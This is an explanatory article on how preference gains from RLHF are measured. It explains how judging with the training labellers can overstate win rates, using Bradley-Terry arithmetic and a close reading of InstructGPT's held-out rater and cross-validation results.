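# Held-out raters and the size of preference gains from human feedback

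## How is a preference gain measured, and who does the judging?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good output but most people can recognise one, as with a fair summary or a tactful reply. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips and marked the one they preferred. Researchers later applied the method to language models, and ChatGPT made it widely known. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest edition September 2026) describes it as one of three parts of "post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The other two are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement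 learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. RLHF mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. No program can check whether those have improved, so developers ask people to judge the trained system's outputs too.

Labellers make the judgements used to train the model, and raters make the judgements used to evaluate it. Often they are the same people, or people whom the developer recruited in the same way. A labeller pool is the labellers of one project, together with the recruitment, screening and instructions they share. A model fitted to its labeller pool's tastes ought to please that pool, but people outside the pool may value only part of the improvement. The part they also value is the shared gain, and the part that only the pool values is the pool-specific gain.

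### From comparisons to a trained model

Training usually starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. They sample several outputs for the same prompt and ask a labeller which is best. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had labellers pick one output out of four. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) showed them two summaries of a Reddit post and had them rate, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, asked for a ranking of four to nine outputs, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. In the two later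 projects, each comparison usually went to only one labeller, to save money or to collect more comparisons, so the training data rarely show whether a second person would have chosen differently.

The comparisons then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also underlies chess ratings. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

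$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, a two-point lead to 88%, and a three-point lead to 95%. The score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, so an output that wins 73 comparisons for every 27 it loses is about one point ahead. One point equals about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

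Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the reward for the output the labeller chose and $r_l$ is the reward for the other. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen output one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, only differences in reward between outputs for the same prompt affect the loss, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own.

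The formula also doesn't account for who is choosing. If two thirds of a pool's choices favour A, the fitted difference is the logarithm of 2, about 0.69, whether every labeller leans mildly towards A or a third of them would never choose it. The reward model has estimated the odds that a member of this pool, working under these instructions, picks A.

Next comes the policy, the language model that developers optimise to score well on the reward model. It writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody judges anything at this stage: the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it carried no human labels at all. Left to itself, this process can push the policy towards text unlike anything the labellers saw, where the reward model's scores are guesswork. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting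 from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives output $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 in their main runs. At that setting, an output that has become a hundred times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23 points, which is roughly the difference between a 50% and a 56% chance of winning a comparison. The penalty also discourages the policy from producing only one kind of answer.

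Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy and retraining. They can also shorten it with Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model. This method has the same penalised objective and relies on the same labellers. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents Bradley-Terry scores and a KL penalty as the standard process. But it has become harder for outsiders to tell whose preferences are used. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, reports that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, largely through specialist vendors, and that the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the newest models is unknown.

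### Win rate and agreement rate

To measure a preference gain, raters compare the policy's outputs with those of a baseline. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the policy's output, with ties usually counted as half a win. A policy that wins 60 comparisons out of 100, ties 10 and loses 30 has a win rate of 65%. Some rating scales don't allow ties, so raters who see no difference must choose one output, which pulls the win rate towards 50%.

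A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. Stiennon and colleagues used the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Their small model trained on human feedback beat those summaries 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate them, beat them 43% of the time. The 61% doesn't measure how often the first model would beat the second, but the Bradley-Terry model gives an estimate. In log-odds, the first model leads the reference summaries by 0.45 and the second trails them by 0.28. The gap of 0.73 implies that the first would win about 67% of direct comparisons.

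Such conversions are rough, because a reported win rate is an average over many prompts. If a policy is three points better than the baseline on half the prompts and one point worse on the other half, its average lead is one point, which would convert to a win rate of 73%. Its actual win rate is the average of 95% and 27%, or 61%. The same arithmetic applies if the halves are groups of raters instead of prompts, and readers can't tell from a single percentage which case they are looking at.

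The agreement rate is the share of comparisons in which two people choose the same output. Stiennon and colleagues left out cases where either person was indifferent, so random clicking would give 50%. Their labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time on the training data. On one subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the closest pairs to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparison. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves chose among four outputs, they agreed about 60% of the time, but this figure isn't directly comparable because guessing would give 25% rather than 50%.

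An agreement rate of 73% can arise in two different ways. Everyone may have the same taste but judge unreliably, picking the better output with probability 0.84, so that two people agree in 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of cases. Or 84% of people may always prefer A and 16% always prefer B, which gives the same rate. Asking each person twice would distinguish the two cases, because only the unreliable judges would change their answers. High agreement within a pool of labellers also does not establish that outsiders would agree with them, since developers often select labellers for agreement and train them towards it. Stiennon and colleagues kept only recruits who met a minimum level of agreement with the researchers, gave them feedback on their choices and dismissed the lowest performers.

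### What an evaluation can hold out

Holding something out means keeping it out of training and using it only for evaluation. In a preference evaluation, a developer can hold out the prompts, the raters or the instructions.

Holding out prompts is routine. Stiennon and colleagues set aside about 5% of their Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues were stricter and split their data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. This guards against a policy that does well only on prompts it was trained on, but not against one that has learned the preferences of particular judges, because the judges apply the same preferences to new prompts. Labellers who like long answers, for example, will like long answers to unfamiliar questions too. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) makes the same distinction for reward models. A held-out test set from the original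 source shows whether a model learned that source's preferences, but only data from elsewhere show whether what it learned is useful for other prompts and response styles.

Held-out raters are people who supplied none of the training data. They can judge responses to old prompts or new ones.

Labellers' judgments also depend on their instructions, which are easier to overlook. The guide that Stiennon and colleagues wrote listed six qualities of a summary, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and told labellers to give more weight to those near the top. Such instructions bring the researchers' own preferences into the data, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge of theirs. A new rater who follows the same guide may favour the trained model because its training rewarded the qualities the guide lists. Instructions can also change between training and evaluation. The InstructGPT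 labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but were told to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Those evaluations used held-out prompts, but their main results still came from the people who had labelled the training data.

### Four degrees of separation between labellers and raters

Raters can stand at different distances from the labellers, and a win rate supports different conclusions at each.

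When the people who labelled the training data also rate the outputs, the win rate shows only whether the policy now produces what those people choose. A low win rate means there is a fault somewhere in the pipeline, but a high one is harder to interpret. Ziegler and colleagues, who used the labelling company Scale AI for both jobs, called the practice "perilous" because it could show that their models had fitted the labellers' judgements, but not that those judgements captured what the researchers cared about.

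New raters from the same vendor can reveal whether the policy has learned the quirks of particular individuals. But they come through the same recruitment channel, for similar pay and normally with the same instructions, and they probably resemble the labellers in background. Of the 21 labellers who answered a survey by Stiennon and colleagues, 45% were American and 30% Filipino; another batch from the same sources might have a similar mix. If the whole pool shares a taste, the new raters will probably share it too, and the win rate will not change. The held-out raters for InstructGPT were of this kind, except that they did not have to pass the labellers' screening test.

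Held-out raters can also be new people hired through another vendor or given other instructions. This tests whether the gain depends on how the original labellers were found or what they were told to value. It is best to change only one of these at a time. If a developer switches vendor and rewrites the guide together, and the win rate drops by ten points, the result won't show which change was responsible. A different vendor also doesn't guarantee different people. Stiennon and colleagues hired through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge, and two years later the InstructGPT team used Upwork and Scale again.

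The judges can be **a sample of the target population**, the people whose preferences the evaluation is meant to measure, such as a product's users. Only such a sample can show directly whether those people prefer the new model, and the developer must first decide who they are. Ouyang and colleagues list several candidates, including customers who build products on a model, the end users of those products and the wider public the model affects. Users who judge answers to their own prompts also have an advantage over hired raters, who must guess what the prompt's writer wanted.

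Many products now collect such judgements by showing a user two answers and recording the choice. Lambert notes that some applications use these choices for training and others only for evaluation. A user whose choices train the next model is one of its labellers, so that user's choices are not held-out evidence about it. Users who choose may also differ from those who ignore the request, so even a large number of votes may not be representative.

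The more the raters differ from the original labellers, the harder it is to explain a gap between their preferences. Suppose a policy wins 70% of comparisons with its labellers and 58% with a sample of users. The users' figure is the one to quote for the product, but the 12-point difference could come from the labellers' individual quirks, the vendor's recruitment, the instructions or all of these. To find out, a developer would also have to run the intermediate tests, using the same prompts and baseline.

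## How can judging with the training labellers overstate a gain?

A rater's preference for a trained model can combine the shared gain, the pool-specific gain and purely personal taste. On the Bradley-Terry scale these parts add up. For rater $i$ in the labeller pool, the trained model's lead over the baseline is

$$d_i = s + p + u_i$$

Here $s$ is the shared part, $p$ is the pool-specific part and $u_i$ is the individual part, which averages to zero across the pool. Rater $i$ chooses the trained model with probability $\sigma(d_i)$. People outside the pool have the same $s$, but their own view of the changes that pleased the pool replaces $p$.

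Suppose that training makes answers more accurate, which everyone likes, and adds bulleted lists, which the labellers like but other people may not. The accuracy is worth 0.8 points and the lists are worth 0.3 points to the labellers. Leaving individual differences aside, the win rates are:

| Rater | Lead of the trained model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the labeller pool | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 75% |
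| Outsider who doesn't care about lists | 0.8 | 69% |
| Outsider who dislikes lists as much as the pool likes them | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 62% |

All three groups prefer the trained model, so the gain is real. But a developer who asked only the labellers would overstate it by 6 percentage points for people who don't care about lists and by 13 for people who dislike them. The developer couldn't detect the problem from the labellers' answers, because a shared part of 1.1 with no pool-specific part would also produce a 75% win rate.

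Differences between individual raters move these averages towards 50% without changing the gap much. If half the raters in each group are one point more favourable than their group's average and half are one point less favourable, the win rate falls from 75% to 71% in the pool and from 69% to 65% among the indifferent outsiders.

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) used this kind of split in *From Social to Individuals*, extending the Bradley-Terry model with a common preference and a separate deviation for each person or group. They applied it to a million film ratings from MovieLens and estimated a common taste and the deviations of 21 occupations. Farmers, tradespeople and artists were furthest from the common taste, and self-employed people, writers and homemakers were among the closest. Their Bradley-Terry version mispredicted 33% of test comparisons on average, against 42% to 47% for seven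 methods that fitted one ranking for everybody. They could separate common tastes from group tastes because they had ratings from many groups, whereas a developer with a single labeller pool has no second group to compare it with.

### Which parts training raises

Raj (2026) points out in *PEBS* that a reward model that ignores who is choosing fits an average rater and need not match any actual person. Individual tastes largely cancel out in that average, but shared preferences and those specific to the labeller pool both remain. The training loss treats them alike, since anything that makes labellers more likely to choose an output raises its reward. The policy then changes in whatever ways increase reward most for the least drift from the starting model. Adding lists may be easier than improving accuracy, and if so, the pool-specific part of the reward can grow quickly.

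The balance between the shared and pool-specific parts can also shift during training. Suppose the shared part rises from 0.6 halfway through to 0.8 at the end, while the pool-specific part rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The labellers would report steady progress throughout, with the win rate in their pool rising from 67% to 75% in the second half. Among indifferent outsiders, it would rise from 65% to 69%. Among outsiders with the opposite taste, it would stay at 62%, because the extra lists cancel out the extra accuracy.

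Some differences between people have no effect on win rates. Raj studied PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Some used only a narrow part of the scale, and others gave higher scores overall. Correcting for these habits reduced the error in predicting people's scores by 8.6%, but the share of pairwise choices predicted correctly stayed at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a person's scale doesn't change which of two answers gets the higher score. A pool of generous scorers is therefore not a problem in itself, since a pool-specific gain requires labellers who would choose different outputs from people outside the pool.

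### Chance quirks and lasting differences

A labeller pool's taste can differ from the target population's for two reasons. The developer may happen to have hired people with unusual tastes, or something about the hiring and the work may push all of the labellers in the same direction:

$$p = c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

In this formula $c$ is the lasting effect of recruitment, screening and instructions, $v_i$ is labeller $i$'s personal quirk and $n$ is the number of labellers. If quirks have a standard deviation of 1 point and the labellers are a random draw, the average quirk is typically about 0.2 points above or below zero for 25 labellers, 0.1 for 100 and 0.05 for 400. The labellers may happen to favour either direction on a quality such as length or tone, and training moves the policy in the direction they favour. For example, the policy learns to write longer or shorter answers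 depending on which they like, and in either case these labellers prefer the result.

These figures assume everyone labels the same amount. If labeller $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the data, the effective number of labellers is $1/\sum w_i^2$, which can be far below the headcount.

Hiring more people in the same way does not reduce $c$. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions that shape it: which qualifications to require, whether to draw people at random, which criteria they should apply, how to word the instructions, and whether to check their answers against the designers' own. Another is whether to remove people who give too many unexpected answers, which may exclude careless workers but also excludes careful ones with unusual tastes. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, for example, favoured labellers who agreed with its researchers. *Three Models* adds that technical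 reports often justify such choices only partly or not at all, so outsiders may have little basis for estimating $c$.

*Cascading Biases* (2022) gives some evidence that shared habits do more harm than a random mixture of habits. Some models were trained on examples from the third of annotators who relied most on a given mental shortcut, and others on the same number of examples from randomly chosen annotators. For almost every shortcut, the first group did worse when tested on the remaining examples.

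The distinction matters for choosing new raters. Suppose the pool-specific part of 0.3 consists of a lasting effect of 0.2 and a chance effect of 0.1. New raters who come through the same channel and follow the same instructions share the 0.2, so their win rate is σ(1.0), or 73%. The win rate among indifferent outsiders is still 69%. A developer who saw the win rate fall from 75% to 73% might conclude that the bias was small, although that drop reflects only the chance effect, which is a third of the bias.

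### Noise and the choice of checkpoint

Labellers also make random mistakes, but these don't inflate a win rate on their own. If labellers prefer one output to another 73% of the time and a random tenth of their choices are flipped, the preferred output wins 68% of the comparisons, and its fitted lead falls from 1 point to just under 0.8. The reward model learns the same preference, but more weakly. With little data, it may also learn some of the mistakes, and the policy may exploit them. But a labeller who chose the wrong output by accident has no reason to favour the outputs that result. They would disappoint labellers and outsiders alike, so an evaluation with either group could detect the failure.

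Noise can nevertheless make two groups appear to have different tastes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes a common model in which each rater has a reliability $\beta$ that multiplies the score difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

A careless rater has a low $\beta$ and makes choices closer to 50:50. Suppose outsiders like accuracy and lists as much as the pool does, so the true lead is 1.1 for everyone, but their reliability is 0.73 while the pool's is 1. The win rate among outsiders is then σ(0.8), or 69%, the same as for reliable outsiders who don't care about lists, but here the fall from 75% is due entirely to carelessness. Asking people twice would help here too. A win rate clearly below 50% would be evidence against carelessness, because purely random errors can't reverse a preference.

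It is hard to avoid this problem by hiring reliable people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tested whether demographic, psychological or behavioural traits predicted how inconsistent annotators were, in PRISM and in a dataset of harm ratings called PluriHarms. These traits added almost nothing to the predictions. Inconsistency depended on the combination of person and topic. Two panels with similar traits may therefore differ in reliability, and a panel that is consistent about cooking may not be consistent about politics.

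Choosing between checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in training, can inflate a win rate in two ways. The first is by favouring checkpoints that scored well by luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 70%, and raters judge each one on a separate set of 200 comparisons. Sampling error is about 3 points per checkpoint, so the best of the ten will score about 75% on average. If the developer selects that checkpoint and reports the same score, about 5 points of the gain are luck. Testing the selected checkpoint on new comparisons would remove this inflation, even with the same raters.

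The second is taste, which new comparisons by the same raters would not remove. Suppose checkpoint A has a shared part of 0.9 and no pool-specific part, while checkpoint B has a shared part of 0.7 and a pool-specific part of 0.4. The pool gives A a 71% win rate and B 75%, so the developer releases B. Outside raters who are indifferent to the pool-specific part would have given A 71% and B 67%. The selection has overstated the gain and picked the model that is worse for these outsiders. The same thing can happen with raters who labelled no training data. Once their votes decide which checkpoint to release, their win rate for it is no longer independent evidence.

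### When the bias is zero or reversed

The bias is zero if labellers and outsiders value the changes equally. This is nearly true when the labellers are a large random sample of the target population. It can also be nearly true of a narrow pool if the task leaves little room for taste. For example, if the baseline often produces gibberish and the trained model doesn't, almost any group will report a similar gain.

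The pool-specific part can also cancel out when both models were trained on the same pool's preferences. If both have learned to write lists, each has the same 0.3-point advantage with that pool, so a comparison between them may show little bias, even though the pool likes both more than outsiders do. The bias would reappear in a comparison with a competitor's model trained on other people's preferences.

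In some cases labellers understate the gain. If the product's users like lists even more than the labellers do, and value them at 0.5 points, the policy's lead among users is 1.3 points and its win rate is 79%, compared with 75% among the labellers. Changing the labellers' instructions, as happened for InstructGPT's final evaluations, can have a similar effect, because they no longer apply the standard that the policy has learned. New raters who put helpfulness first might have liked InstructGPT better than the labellers did.

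A bias can appear or disappear between evaluations of the same model. *HERO* (2026) points out that when different mixtures of people label two models, the measured difference partly reflects the change in the mixture. In the example above, suppose raters who like lists and raters who dislike them each supply half of the judgements in the first round, giving an overall win rate of 69%. If the raters who like lists supply 80% of the judgements in the next round, the win rate rises to 72% with no change in the model.

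### Evidence from datasets and AI judges

Before RLHF became common, researchers showed that a model can depend on the particular people who produced its data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets of language-understanding problems. OpenBookQA has 5,457 science questions by 84 writers, CommonsenseQA has 11,096 questions by 132 writers, and MNLI has about 400,000 sentence pairs by 380 writers. For each dataset, they set aside all the examples by a group of five writers and trained the language model BERT on the rest. They then compared its accuracy on the five writers' examples with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

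On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell with the new writers in all five groups tested, by 12 to 23 percentage points. The groups were small, and the 23-point drop comes from about 44 questions, so its exact size is uncertain. The fall across all five groups is stronger evidence than that figure. On CommonsenseQA, the changes ranged from a fall of 9.5 points to a rise of 6.5, with large variation between runs. On MNLI, they ranged from a fall of 4.6 points to a rise of 2.5.

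The new writers might have written harder questions. To test this, Geva and colleagues held out the five most productive writers in each dataset one at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size constant. If the questions were only harder, adding examples from the same writer should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose rapidly by 10 to 20 points. On MNLI it barely changed, which suggests that difficulty explained most of the variation there. The test is good evidence that BERT relied on writers' habits, although it didn't cover the five-person groups that produced the 23-point drop.

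MNLI is much larger than the other two datasets, and its writers contributed more evenly. In OpenBookQA, one person wrote 24% of the questions and five people wrote 53%. By the formula for the effective number of labellers, the quirks of 84 people who contributed this unevenly average out no better than those of about 12 people who contributed equally.

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to preference training. Geva's annotators wrote the examples, so the text contained their vocabulary and sentence patterns. A preference labeller usually only chooses between outputs that a model wrote, and that choice reveals much less about the person. The measures also differ, because these effects are drops in accuracy on questions with known answers, while preference gains are measured by win rate.

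Experiments with AI judges suggest how much this distinction might matter. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on data from large ones, then used the large ones as judges. They calculated how far each judge's win rate for its own trainee exceeded the average of two judges' win rates, as a percentage of that average. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the judges, the excess was 23.6% when the judges had written the training answers, but only 5.2% when they had chosen between pairs of answers. The excess was also smaller when the judge was less closely related to the model that produced the data, at 8.9% for another model in the same series and 2.8% for one from a different series by the same company. Much of the bias seems to come from style, since rewriting the answers to remove their style in a separate test reduced the excess for one pair of judges from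 17.5% to 9.0%. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the judges, however, the bias was close to zero.

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, simulated two companies that each sell training data and also evaluate their clients' models. GPT-4o played one company's annotators and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the other's. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers in 50.7% of comparisons, but Claude preferred that model in only 39.1%. Because Claude had trained the opponent, the gap between these figures, 0.47 in log-odds, combines both judges' biases. If the biases are equal, each accounts for about 0.23, and a neutral judge would choose GPT-4o's trainee about 45% of the time, a modest loss instead of a near tie. The simulated annotators wrote answers rather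 than choosing between them, so the simulation probably overstates the effect of training on choices alone. Bansal and Maini also note that they did not see this effect in the public rankings run by Scale AI, which both sells training data and evaluates models.

### New raters and new prompts

A gain can also shrink because the prompts or outputs have changed. A reward model trained on coding questions may fail on medical ones even if the same people judge both. Many comparisons between datasets combine this kind of domain shift with a rater shift, which is a change in who is judging.

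*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* shows how hard it is to separate the two. The study trained stronger reward models on preference labels from weaker ones and tested them on other datasets. One Llama model learned from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. It predicted 75.7% of the choices in HelpSteer3's own test set but only 54.4% of those in Anthropic Helpful, another set of human preferences, where guessing would give 50%.

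The study's other results divide this 21.3-point fall into three parts. A model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own human labels reached only 72.6% on that dataset, so 3.1 points of the fall would remain even with training on the right dataset. A model trained on HelpSteer3's human labels, rather than the weak model's, reached 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, so the weak labels account for another 6.6 points. The remaining 11.7 points come from learning one dataset's human preferences and predicting the other's. This pair was harder than average, as the same kind of loss averaged 5.2 points across all the pairs of datasets in the study.

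A change of labellers may explain some of the 11.7 points, but the datasets differ in many other ways. On average, HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long as Anthropic Helpful's, and its preferred answers are about seven times as long. HelpSteer3 also has graded judgements from several people for each comparison, while Anthropic Helpful has a simple choice between two answers. By its own account, the study can't separate these causes, so its figures don't estimate how much new raters alone would reduce a gain.

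## What did the InstructGPT test with held-out labellers show?

Ouyang and colleagues had the labellers who supplied InstructGPT's training data do the main evaluation, and had a separate group who had supplied none of it judge the models too. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. This test came closer to changing only the people than a comparison between datasets does, since that also changes the prompts and outputs. How informative the result is depends on how different the two groups were and what they compared.

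### How OpenAI chose its labellers

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. The contractors wrote example answers, which the researchers used to fine-tune GPT-3 before any reinforcement learning. The contractors also ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and later rated the finished models.

Candidates first had to pass a screening test with four parts. They flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political passages, and ranked several outputs for the same prompt. The researchers compared both the flags and the rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of seven. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group,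 so the researchers used these answers to look for a team that could cover many areas between them.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flags and on rankings, and six out of seven for the written answers, but the researchers made the final choice subjectively. Still, 75% is fairly high for rankings, given that the labellers they hired later agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

After hiring the labellers, the researchers trained them, revised the instructions as the project went on and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They kept the team small to make this close contact easier. If all 40 labelled similar amounts, most chance differences in their judgements would average out, but close supervision could still shift the whole team's judgements in the same direction.

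Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary demographic survey. 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the others came from seven more countries. About three quarters were under 35, and 89% had at least an undergraduate degree. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the group does not represent everyone who will use the models or be affected by them.

### What the labellers preferred

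For the main evaluation, the labellers saw prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They rated each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction. They then ranked all the outputs for the prompt. The guidelines encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality.

The labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons (95% confidence interval). Both models have 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The labellers even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the largest GPT-3.

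GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, so it often failed to treat a prompt as a request. The researchers therefore also tested it with a "few-shot" prompt, which puts worked examples before the user's instruction. InstructGPT won 71 ± 4% of comparisons against this version. Its lead on the Bradley-Terry scale fell from 1.73 points to 0.90, so the few-shot prompt alone closed about half of the gap.

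The other baselines were three fine-tuned versions of GPT-3. The supervised model was trained on the labellers' example answers, without reinforcement learning. Another was trained on FLAN and the third on T0, which are both collections of public language tasks with written instructions.

| Baseline (175 billion parameters) | InstructGPT's win rate | Influence of the labellers' preferences on the baseline |
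|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | None |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% | The reward model chose the prompt |
| Supervised model | 73 ± 2% | Trained on the labellers' answers; the reward model chose the version |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% | The reward model chose the checkpoint |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% | The reward model chose the checkpoint |

The last column matters because a gain specific to one pool of labellers can cancel out when their taste has shaped both models. To choose the few-shot prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good examples, and they used the one that the reward model scored highest. That baseline may therefore also suit the labellers slightly better than it suits other people. Only in the comparison with unprompted GPT-3 did the labellers' taste shape just one of the two models.

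The researchers also used human ratings to choose which InstructGPT models to keep. They trained versions with different learning rates, which control the size of each training step, and picked the checkpoints with the highest average ratings. If the labellers gave those ratings, their taste influenced the selection as well as the training.

### The held-out raters

Ouyang and colleagues describe the held-out labellers, who came from the same vendors as the training labellers but weren't screened, in two sentences. They don't report the group's size or its instructions, so readers can't tell whether the result came from a handful of people or several dozen. The survey of nationality, age and education covers only the training labellers, so it can't show how much the two groups differed.

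The results for this group appear in a four-panel chart rather than as percentages, with one panel for each combination of two groups of raters and two sets of prompts. Customers wrote one set for earlier InstructGPT models and the other for GPT-3. The second set matters because prompts written for InstructGPT put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Each panel shows how often a model beat the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, so none directly shows how often the held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

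Ouyang and colleagues conclude from the chart that the held-out raters ranked the models much as the labellers did, and that every InstructGPT model still greatly outperformed the GPT-3 baselines. Converting these results would not give a reliable held-out counterpart to the 85%. In the labellers' ratings, for example, InstructGPT beat the supervised model 73.4% of the time, and the FLAN model beat the supervised model 29.8% of the time. From those two rates, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but the measured figure was 78%.

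"About the same rate" is also consistent with a modest difference. If each group's win rate had an uncertainty of ±3 percentage points, the difference between them would have an uncertainty of about ±4. If 0.3 points of InstructGPT's 1.73-point lead were specific to the labeller pool, as in the earlier example with bulleted lists, the win rate among people indifferent to that part would be 81% rather than 85%. That fall is about as large as the uncertainty, so the test could easily miss it. The true uncertainty is larger if the held-out raters were few and differed from one another.

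The held-out raters agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the training labellers. The difference of almost 5 points is too large to be sampling error alone, if the comparisons were independent. It is also surprising because only the training labellers had to show that they agreed with the researchers. The held-out raters may have had easier choices. The training comparisons came mostly from supervised models, whose outputs may have been similar, while an evaluation that includes GPT-3 has more obvious failures. The held-out raters may also have been more careful or had more similar tastes.

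The reason for the held-out raters' higher agreement affects how to read the win rates, since more consistent raters give win rates further from 50%. If the two groups share one taste and differ only in how often they err at random, their agreement rates imply that the held-out raters are about 16% more decisive on the log-odds scale. A lead of 85% with the held-out raters would then be only 82% with people as inconsistent as the training labellers, so greater consistency could have hidden a loss of about 3 points. This calculation doesn't apply if the held-out raters agreed more only because their comparisons were easier.

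### Leaving out a fifth of the labellers

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can predict the choices of labellers whose data it was not trained on. They split the labellers into five groups that had supplied roughly equal amounts of data. Using five-fold cross-validation, they trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. They trained each of the five models three times with different random seeds, since chance can affect the result of training.

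The reward models predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of the choices made by labellers in their training groups, and 69.6 ± 0.9% of those made by the group left out. Random guessing would predict 50%. The models therefore did 22.4 points better than chance with familiar labellers and 19.6 points better with unfamiliar ones. The loss of 2.8 points is one eighth of the accuracy above chance:

$$\frac{72.4 - 69.6}{72.4 - 50} = \frac{2.8}{22.4} = 0.125$$

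If the two errors are independent, the loss is 2.8 ± 1.0 points, or between about 8% and 17% of the accuracy above chance.

This test is narrower than the one with held-out raters because all five groups passed the same screening test, followed the same guidance and talked to the same researchers. Any preferences the whole team picked up this way would help the reward model predict the group left out, just as they help with the other four. In the terms used earlier, the test can detect chance quirks, $v_i$, but not the lasting effect of recruitment, screening and instructions, $c$.

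The test can also miss large differences between individuals, because a reward model learns only an average taste. With 40 labellers in five equal groups, each model would train on 32 people, who would each supply about 3% of the data. It would predict an unusual person's choices poorly even if that person had helped to train it. A small drop in accuracy on held-out labellers shows that the groups had similar average tastes, but individuals within them may still have disagreed a great deal. Their agreement rate of 72.6% suggests that they often chose differently.

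### Why a small loss in prediction can hide a larger loss in win rate

The 2.8-point gap in reward model accuracy does not show whether new raters would lower InstructGPT's win rate by a similar amount. Accuracy is an average over the comparisons in the dataset, most of which involved outputs from supervised models. Training the policy to increase the reward then changes its outputs, and a quality that rarely decided those comparisons may become common in the new outputs.

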